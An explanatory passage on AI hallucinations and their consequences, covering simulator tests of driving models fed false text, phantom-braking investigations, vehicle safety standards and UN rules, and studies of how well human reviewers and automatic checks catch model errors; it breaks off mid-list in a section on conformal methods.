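A hallucination in a model's text matters for safety only if it changes the driving. Nguyen and colleagues, who work at Uber, tested whether it does by running the driving models ORION and two versions of Alpamayo in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each scene had one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, and three language models judged whether the driving model's text mentioned it or invented something else. The language models' labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 200 samples.

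In the pedestrian scenes, ORION's text contained a hallucination 60% to 72% of the time, even after the researchers excluded a phantom car it repeatedly reported. The two Alpamayo models had rates of 3% to 21%. ORION also left out real hazards. When a pedestrian was in its lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, its text mentioned the person only 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for both Alpamayo models. When it mentioned a red light within 10 metres, it gave the wrong colour nearly half the time.

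The researchers then replaced the models' text with their own and left the images unchanged. On an empty road, they made Alpamayo 1.5 continue from text that falsely reported a pedestrian or a car. The table shows how much less distance it covered than in an ordinary run, averaged over seven runs.

| Inserted text | After 2 seconds | After 4 seconds | After 5.9 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text, as a control | 0.0 m | 0.2 m | 0.6 m |
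| False pedestrian | 1.6 m | 7.7 m | 14.9 m |
| False car | 2.1 m | 10.2 m | 20.1 m |

The losses for the false car correspond to a deceleration of about 1.2 metres per second squared, a fifth of the braking in the highway example, so the false text caused a clear slowdown but not an emergency stop. False text that Alpamayo generated itself could have a larger effect. In all four attempts at a suburban route, it got stuck and failed to finish while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers inserted an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

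False reassurance was more dangerous. Alpamayo normally stopped for a real pedestrian near the kerb, but when the inserted text claimed that the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four runs. With the same text, it hit a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four runs. It still stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane, which suggests that a hazard has to be visually prominent to override a false sentence.

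ORION's text also affected its driving, regardless of what the text meant. A passage that made it slow down had almost the same effect with its words shuffled, and repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Its explanations are therefore poor evidence of why it brakes, and reducing the hallucinations in them might not make it drive more safely. Alpamayo's explanations are more informative because they influence its path, but this also means an error in them can change where the car goes.

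The effects measured in Alpamayo are probably larger than they would be on real roads. It was trained on real footage, so the simulated images were unfamiliar and may have made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues treat the measured effects as upper bounds and expect its hallucination rate to be lower on familiar images. ORION was trained on CARLA, so this explanation doesn't apply to its results.

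### Unexpected braking and crashes on real roads

Cars braked for no apparent reason long before developers put language models in them. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Drivers reported sudden braking on highways while driver assistance was on. That month, NHTSA also began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints about their automatic emergency braking.

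These complaints don't give a hallucination rate. The Tesla figure amounts to about one complaint for every 1,200 cars, but most drivers probably don't report a brief needless slowdown. Some complaints may also concern a misread speed limit or a real hazard the driver didn't see.

NHTSA's investigation of Zoox is closer to the highway example. The agency opened it in May 2024 after two of the company's automated test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists rear-ended them. Zoox recalled the software the following year. None of these investigations established that a generative model had hallucinated an obstacle.

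The largest set of crash data for driverless cars comes from Waymo's 270 million miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. In its September 2026 analysis, the company reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in those cities. Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93% lower, those involving cyclists 86% lower and those involving motorcyclists 82% lower.

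Waymo wrote this analysis itself, but outsiders have examined some of the research behind it. Quartz (2026) reports that the research is peer-reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of the first 56 million miles, which found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The reduction has therefore held steady while the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

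Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is an 82% reduction, its cars had about 185 injury crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so this total should include any injury crashes in which its car braked for a phantom object and was hit from behind. Injury crashes caused by phantoms therefore can't have been more frequent than that, and were probably much rarer, since other drivers cause many crashes. Phantoms themselves could still be common if on-board checks removed nearly all of them or the road behind was usually clear.

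## What proof of reliability do vehicle regulators ask for?

Vehicle regulators increasingly expect manufacturers to combine evidence about different causes of error in a safety case, the same kind of structured argument that the NHS requires for AI scribes. For example, a car can brake for a pedestrian who isn't there because a chip has failed, because its software mistook a poster for a person, or because its developers trained the model on badly labelled images. Engineers have a separate standard for each of these problems. The United Nations rules of June 2026 take the safety-case approach but set no maximum hallucination rate, and the United States doesn't have to adopt them.

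### A broken chip, a misread poster and a badly trained model

| Standard | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Faults in electronics and software | A damaged memory chip shifts a parked car into the lane |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards in a system that works as designed | Low sun makes a shadow look like a person |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Weaknesses in a machine-learning component | The training images include hardly any wheelchair users |

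These standards are voluntary. A UN group on AI in vehicles draws on all three in its draft reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises regulatory papers.

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards that a fault could cause and give each one three ratings. Severity, from S1 to S3, is how bad the injuries could be. Exposure, from E1 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability, from C1 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm. Together the ratings give an integrity level from A to D, which sets how strict the development and testing must be. As a shortcut, engineers can add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

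Suppose a fault could make a car brake hard on a busy highway. An engineer might rate severity S3, because a high-speed crash from behind can kill, and exposure E4, because cars spend much of their time with traffic behind them. If the car has a driver who can cancel the braking with the accelerator, and at least 90% of drivers would do so in time, controllability is C2 and the hazard is level C. In a driverless car nobody can cancel the braking, so the controllability rating may rise to C3 and the hazard to level D.

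For level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ an hour. The target covers only random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip, although people often quote it as if it covered the whole car. Engineers calculate the hardware's failure rate from the failure rates of its components and the share of failures that self-checks detect. If the software mistakes a poster for a person while the camera is working perfectly, the error doesn't count towards the total. A car with one perception error every 100 hours, as in the earlier worked example, could therefore meet the hardware target, even though its perception errors would be a million times as frequent as the failures the target allows. The target also excludes software bugs. Every copy of a program has the same bugs, so ISO 26262 relies on development methods, reviews and tests to find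 them instead of setting a failure rate.

ISO 21448, which covers the poster, deals with "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken, because the system isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers look for conditions that trigger mistakes, such as low sun, steam from a manhole or a picture on a bus, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive. They must also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, using road tests and simulation, until the remaining risk is below a limit they have set themselves. The rule of three applies to this search, so finding rare triggers takes a great deal of driving.

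ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the machine-learning component. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is one that ISO can publish before it has the agreement needed for a full standard. If the car must recognise people at night in the rain, developers need enough correctly labelled images of such scenes, a separate set for testing, and a plan for noticing when real conditions differ from those in either set. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to decide what error rate is acceptable.

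Mahawatta Dona and colleagues argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give little concrete guidance on verifying driving features built on vision-language models. Their conclusion that these features fall outside both standards seems too strong, since a hallucinated pedestrian is the sort of hazard that ISO 21448 describes. But the lack of guidance is a real problem, because a developer may know that the hazard belongs in the analysis and still have no accepted way to test a model that can describe the same scene differently each time.

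### A small safety case for phantom braking

No test can show that a vehicle never brakes hard for objects that are not there, so a developer first needs a claim that evidence could support. An invented example is that the car brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared for a non-existent object less than once in 10,000 hours.

The argument must include a reason why that limit is low enough. If one needless hard stop in 50 injures someone, phantom braking would cause an injury every 500,000 hours. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers averaging 25 miles per hour have a reported injury about every 52,000 hours. Phantom braking would therefore cause about a tenth as many injuries as human driving, which leaves room for injuries from the car's other mistakes.

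The developer also has to explain why the car stays below the limit. The explanation relies on tracking, a second type of sensor, and a rule that the car slows only gently until both sensors agree.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The checks remove nearly all phantoms | Engineers plant 3,000 phantoms in sensor recordings, and none causes hard braking | Natural phantoms may be harder to reject |
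| The whole car stays below the limit | Test cars drive 30,000 hours without a needless hard stop | The tests may include little rain, or reviewers may have excused a needless stop |
| One needless stop in 50 injures someone | Engineers measure the gaps to following cars and simulate the braking | Gaps may be shorter in another city |
| The checks don't hide real people | Cars brake for dummies and for pedestrians in recordings | The tests may miss unusual clothing or postures |

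The last row is there because a car that never braked at all would satisfy the original claim perfectly.

A hundred cars driving day and night could collect the 30,000 hours in less than two weeks. The main attraction of a safety case is that it can use needless hard stops, which are common enough to measure before release, unlike deaths. Its weak point is the estimate of how often those stops injure someone. If one stop in five caused an injury, rather than one in 50, needless stops alone would injure people about as often as human drivers do, and 30,000 hours without a needless stop would not show that the cars were safe enough.

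If only 3,000 of the test hours were on wet roads, the 95% upper bound for those roads would be one needless stop in 1,000 hours, ten times the limit in the claim. The developer would have to address that doubt by testing more in the rain or keeping the car off wet roads.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. Phil Koopman, the critic of crash dashboards quoted earlier, led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, and it calls for an independent assessment of the safety case. It doesn't prescribe test methods or pass marks, so it complements the ISO standards.

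UL 4600 also calls for developers to link claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim is false once cars are in use. The obvious indicator here is needless hard stops per hour. A fleet at the claimed limit would average two in its first 20,000 hours. If it had eight, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand, the developer should conclude that the claim is wrong and act before anyone is hurt.

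Other indicators are useful only if they predict crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested some on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. At telling crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those are good scores for warning signs, but the data come from a study of human drivers. An automated car may crash for different reasons, such as reacting to a phantom object on an empty road, where the distance to the vehicle ahead gives no warning.

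### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for systems that perform the whole driving task (summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). The rules come in two parallel texts, one for each of two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States.

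The manufacturer needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft, notes that this system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. An audit can establish that the company investigates needless braking properly, but not that such braking is rare.

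The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible. Credibility matters for hallucinations because a simulator that never generates steam, glare or reflections will trigger few phantom detections. A June proposal to amend the global text would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

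The safety case brings this evidence together for the roads, weather, light and other conditions in which the manufacturer intends the car to drive. After release, the manufacturer monitors the cars and reports problems. According to Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, the draft includes three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant ones, and periodic reports on wider trends. The cars must also record safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. These data could help an investigator find out whether a car braked for something real.

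### Why there are so few pass marks

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026)). The draft's performance requirements are general, and Sidley points out that none are objective and quantitative. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision".

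If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian in all 60 track tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 5%, and that bound applies only to pedestrians who behave like the dummy. A developer could also tune the car to pass a published test. Under the draft guidance, assessors instead use the manufacturer's own safety case to help choose confirmatory tests, which may be virtual and may go beyond the conditions the car was designed for (GlobalAutoRegs).

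Without pass marks, much depends on who assesses the case. In September, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Differences between assessors matter more than they would in a purely national system, because a lenient authority's approval can let a car into other countries. The Forum's working party on automated vehicles has set up workshops, first held in October, where authorities can compare their interpretations (minutes on GlobalAutoRegs).

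Needless braking could breach a separate requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably, which raises the question of what a car should brake for. Stopping suddenly for a real pigeon creates the same problem for the driver behind as stopping for a hallucinated obstacle. According to GlobalAutoRegs, experts considered a proposal in May by the organisation Sentient Futures to count animals as road users, and some questioned whether cars should then have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision.

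Fixed tests are still useful as a minimum. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported one. A car that fails such an easy test shouldn't be on the road, but passing it would show very little about rare phantoms.

### When they take effect, and what the United States has to do

A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. A country can also accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, about a month after adoption.

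Global Technical Regulation No. 26 needed only the vote to be formally established, but it has legal force only in countries that write it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start a process to incorporate some or all of it. A country that concludes it can't do so must give the Forum its reason in writing. The United States must therefore consider the rules but can decline them.

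Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a ban on causing collisions doesn't define a test for manufacturers to run. The text may still influence American practice, because a company that needs a safety case to sell cars in Europe or Japan will have one to show NHTSA as well. By contrast, China's representative described a national regulation based on the UN draft with additional, more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

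### Self-certification and crash reports in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if something seems wrong. No federal standard yet sets how well an automated driving system must perceive the road. A company can therefore put a driverless car with compliant brakes and lights on the road without showing NHTSA how often the car detects objects that aren't there, although states such as California require permits.

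Consumer Reports warns that safety cases in this system could end up "functioning as unreviewed self-attestations", and asks for independent verification. The concern is fair, because the invented case above looks convincing until someone asks where the one-in-50 figure came from, and the company that wrote the case has the least reason to ask.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and opened a docket for comments on 31 July 2026. The proposed topics include safety cases, testing methods and monitoring after deployment. NHTSA will accept comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so manufacturers may wait some time for the final version.

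Crash reports are the main federal source of evidence. Since 2021, a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and more advanced driver assistance. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew this data collection for three years, streamlined to focus on safety-critical information.

These crash reports don't include the miles driven. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to collect mileage, because calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as crash counts. It also wants each report to state whether the car was operating outside its intended conditions, whether a system had failed, and whether someone was assisting remotely.

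Even those additions would not identify a hallucination. A car that brakes for a phantom object may be within its intended conditions, with every component working, and the report would describe a rear-end crash caused by the driver behind. Investigators would need to compare what the car detected with the video. Needless braking that causes no crash may not appear in the reports. Owners' complaints started the Tesla investigation, but a robotaxi has no owner at the wheel to notice and report the problem. The UN's periodic reports on trends could fill this gap if authorities treat needless braking as a performance issue worth reporting. The draft guidance discusses a proposal to count such issues as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of their frequency and severity.

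### How safe is a careful and competent driver?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer. The government authorises each type of vehicle and can act if it proves unsafe in use. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to give false or misleading safety information. As of July 2026, much of the secondary legislation had yet to be made, and Britain was likely to rely on the UN rules for the technical side of approval, according to Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*.

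The UN rules use nearly the same standard, a "competent and careful" driver. This standard is stricter than the average-driver benchmark that Waymo uses. In its report on automated vehicles, the Scottish Law Commission weighed it against two alternatives, being safer than the average driver and being as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident. Some respondents to its consultation thought all three were too low.

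The phrase can set a standard for individual acts or for a rate of harm. British criminal law uses it in the first sense, treating driving as dangerous if it falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. On that reading, a hard stop for a non-existent pedestrian looks like a failure every time. On the second, a car might occasionally make this mistake and still be safer than a careful human because it avoids many others. The Act's "level of safety" fits the second meaning better. But without good mileage figures for careful drivers, a manufacturer has to estimate its own benchmark. Consumer Reports makes a similar objection to the UN wording, calling the comparison insufficient without objective criteria. A clarification proposed in the UN group would leave manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the standard.

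The EU has come closest to setting a numerical safety target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of driverless systems, as first published suggested one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion and let manufacturers justify another. At 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate in 2013. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death, nearly three times the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. Even a regulator that sets a target therefore has to accept a safety case instead of direct proof. The target also covers deaths from every cause, so the manufacturer would have to decide how much of it to allow for hallucinations.

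### When a person is still the fallback

The UN has a separate regulation for driver control assistance systems, which steer the car and control its speed. Drivers remain responsible under this regulation and must permanently monitor both the road and the system. A manufacturer can therefore count on the driver to correct some of the system's mistakes, which it can't do for a driverless car. Whether drivers manage to do this is a separate question about human supervision.

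Phantom braking shows the limits of this division of responsibility. If an assisted car brakes needlessly at 6 metres per second squared and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car slows by about 20 miles per hour before the driver responds. The driver is legally in control throughout, but may react too late to prevent a collision with the car behind.

Some automated systems fall between these two cases because they drive by themselves but can hand control to a fallback user. Canada, three European countries and a road safety group have proposed stricter rules for that handover. The fallback user would have to be in a position to use the controls, and if they did not take over in time, the car would move to a safer state, such as a stop on the shoulder. These proposals help when the system detects that it needs a person, but a confident hallucination does not trigger a request to take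 over.

### Generative models and end-to-end driving

The UN rules are technology-neutral, so a car whose path comes from a vision-language-action model has to meet the same requirements as any other car. This is better than the exclusion in the US bank guidance, but it means the manufacturer must work out for itself how to show that such a model is safe.

In October 2026, Japan asked the UN group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of Japan's paper, Japan sees benefits such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. Its concerns are that people can't see how the model decides, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Difficulty finding the cause could conflict with the draft guidance, which calls for a root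 cause analysis of any collision the system has during testing. Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and only then amend the rules.

Experiments on ORION showed that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily explain why the car braked. A safety case should cite that reasoning as evidence only after tests have shown that it determines the car's path.

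Regulators also disagree about updates. In 2024, the Forum recommended that AI software updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification (GlobalAutoRegs, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles*, 2024). In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, training, testing and change control, so that model updates would not need re-approval. This would let manufacturers fix known faults sooner, but an audit of their procedures wouldn't reveal new phantom obstacles after retraining unless those procedures included measuring needless braking again.

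The UN's AI group has included generative AI in its definitions and plans to submit its reference document in June 2027. The document will describe uses, risks and good practice but will not set requirements. The group responsible for the driving rules has end-to-end systems on its work list and must deliver its draft amendments by January 2029.

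## Can human review or automatic checks make up for an unreliable model?

Human review and automatic checks can each remove a large share of a model's errors, but in tests so far neither has removed nearly all of them. Doctors who had found the right answer on their own kept it only about 65% of the time when a language model gave them wrong advice. Automatic checks can cover far more output than people can, but they also flag many correct answers, and someone has to deal with each flag.

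### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of how wrong AI advice affects diagnosis. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan took part, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

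In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the false advice was probably larger.

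*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. It compares 736 answers that physicians gave unaided with their answers to the same questions with a model's help. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong advice 64.6% of the time (95% range: 51% to 78%). For the clinic in the earlier example, a catch rate of 65% instead of 90% would raise expected harms from 20 a year to 70. Doctors may catch more errors in notes, though, because they heard the conversation.

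A doctor who agrees with an AI assistant's wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this in 260 simulated consultations with 13 family doctors. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The 17-point difference is a fairer estimate of the assistant's influence than the 55.8%, but it was not statistically significant.

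The assistant also helped doctors list the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3%, so its wrong suggestions did not cancel out its benefits. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Does experience protect?

Two experiments on breast imaging had conflicting results on how well experience protects against wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 invented case reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. In an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated real mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

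| Readers | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents (2026) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents (2026) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (earlier study) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (earlier study) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (earlier study) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 2026 figures are for recommending the right next step, such as a biopsy, and the earlier ones are for rating the image. The 2026 study also made it easier for readers to become suspicious. In that study, half of the estimates were wrong, by at least 33 percentage points, and the advanced residents gave them a median confidence score of 1 out of 5. In the earlier study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Real products are usually right, so the earlier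 study is probably the better guide to how experienced doctors behave after months with a reliable tool.

A trial in real clinics gives some counter-evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who didn't, which makes wholesale copying unlikely. But the comparison included no planted errors, so it can't show how many errors the doctors would have caught.

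### Why reviewers miss rare and fluent errors

Review can work very well when errors are common and easy to see. According to the review article *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often leaves a word that makes no sense in its sentence. This is easier to notice than a language model's false sentence, which usually reads as well as the true ones around it.

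Rare errors give reviewers less reason to keep looking. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) describes a scribe pilot in which 94.7% of notes had no serious errors and doctors signed nearly 15% without edits. The commentary treats the unedited notes as a warning that doctors may not be checking carefully. That may be right, but a doctor who carefully reads a correct note also has nothing to change. To measure how carefully doctors check, a hospital would have to plant errors in the notes and count how many the doctors correct.

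Checking also takes time, and a reviewer under pressure can save that time only by checking less. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, editing the million notes in the earlier example would take 75,000 hours a year. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer correcting an AI-drafted message than they would have spent writing one.

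*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* reports that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average. That leaves less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Even experienced radiologists miss up to 10% of subtle errors that matter clinically. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify.

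Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is no false statement for a reviewer to notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* concludes that doctors may need direct access to the source notes to verify a summary. A link from each sentence to its source would help them find an invented diagnosis, but not an allergy the summary leaves out.

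### Drivers have seconds

A supervising driver has to notice an error and correct it almost at once. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The supervising driver had been looking at her phone, and the Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

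One crash can't provide a catch rate, but the distance a car travels before its driver responds shows why attention matters. At 30 metres per second, a driver watching the road who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels 45 metres before braking or steering. If the driver first needs three more seconds to look up and understand the scene, the distance is 135 metres. To measure a catch rate for hallucinations, researchers would have to plant phantom objects, or remove real ones, in a driving simulator and count how often drivers respond in time.

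There seem to be no similar trials with financial reviewers. An analyst can check a revenue figure against the filing, which should be easier than judging a diagnosis. But a reviewer has no single number to look up when checking an argument about why revenue fell, so the medical results may be a better guide there.

### Can training or a better screen help?

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, the planted errors misled physicians who had taken the 20-hour course. The course may still have reduced the errors' effect, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

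Changing what physicians saw on the screen had more success. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light-coloured rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

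The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark score. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so the warning colour also had far more real errors to mark than it would have in ordinary use.

Citations can make human reviewers less likely to reject wrong answers. In the study of false reliance, physicians rated whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. They resisted 92% of wrong answers without a supporting source but only 35% of those with one. They adopted 34% of correct answers without a supporting source and 77% of those with one. Part of this difference may arise because physicians who already find an answer convincing are readier to accept its sources. Still, a citation seems to increase trust in both right and wrong answers. Explanations also sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more, according to *Cognitive reshaping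 and resurgence of humanness*.

### Comparing each claim with a source

An automatic source check splits an answer into separate claims, looks for a passage about each one, and judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or doesn't mention it. In an example from Pesaranghader and Li, a model gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25%. The check retrieves the current rate, 5.00%, and flags the answer.

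A source check can fail because the search returns the wrong information or because the source is wrong. If the search returns last year's rate, the software may pass an outdated answer or flag a correct one. If the source is wrong, a claim that repeats its error will match it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding AI-written notes with tentative, unsupported diagnoses to real hospital records. The diagnoses appeared in later summaries, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect them. Once the false diabetes entry that led to the London screening invitation was in the patient's record, a source check would have passed it too.

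Strict checks can also reject sound medical reasoning. If a patient describes pain when urinating, the note may record a suspected urinary infection, which a doctor could reasonably infer even though nobody mentioned it in the conversation. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that many evaluations count such inferences as hallucinations. A hospital can reduce these false alarms by letting the software accept inferences, but the software will then accept some bad ones too. Because these checks only examine claims in the answer, they can't find omissions.

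### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Semantic entropy, a method from 2024, measures how much a set of answers disagrees in meaning rather than wording. The software asks the model the same question several times, with a setting that allows its answers to vary, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then:

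semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the software asks ten times for the 2025 revenue of Northmere Tools, the invented company whose filing gives $48.2 million.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven say $48.2 million, two $52.6 million, one $61.3 million | 0.80 | Flag |
| All ten say $48.2 million | 0 | Pass |
| All ten say $52.6 million | 0 | Pass, although the answer is wrong |

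The last row shows that any check for disagreement will pass a mistake the model makes every time. Pesaranghader and Li suggest also checking the model's calibration, but that requires past questions with known answers. They add that a long answer needs a separate test for each fact. The setting that controls how much the answers vary also needs tuning, they note, because too much variety creates disagreement and too little hides it.

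Generating ten answers also takes time, which a moving car may not have. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method that looks for uncertainty inside the model while it produces a single answer. The method treats internal signals as evidence for or against each possible next word, then measures how strongly the signals conflict and how much evidence is missing. In tests on four vision-language models, conflict tended to be high when the models hallucinated, and evidence tended to be missing when the inputs were unfamiliar.

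The method was up to 10.5% better, in relative terms, than strong alternatives at separating good outputs from bad ones. This is a modest gain, enough to raise a score of 0.70 to about 0.77 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method also requires access to the model's internal signals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Using a second model as judge

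A second language model can check an answer for errors. This seems to work best when the second model only has to compare two texts. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a second model checked whether the first had repeated a clinician's diagnoses. It found 99% of the repetitions, and 95% of those it reported were real.

Finding a clinically relevant error in a medical report is harder than comparing texts, because it requires knowing what the report should say. Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* that two general models could not do this reliably when given no examples. Newer models may do better. But a high score for comparing texts doesn't show that a model can recognise a wrong diagnosis, so each use of a model as a judge needs its own test against experts.

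### Removing claims until an error limit holds

Conformal methods use past errors to set a cutoff that comes with a statistical guarantee. For language models, one version works like this:

1. Experts label every claim in a set of past answers as right or wrong, and software gives each claim a confidence score.
2. For each past answer, the software finds the lowest cutoff that removes every wrong claim.
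3. It sorts these cutoffs and chooses one high enough for the required share of answers.
4. In each new answer, it removes every claim that scores at or below the chosen cutoff.

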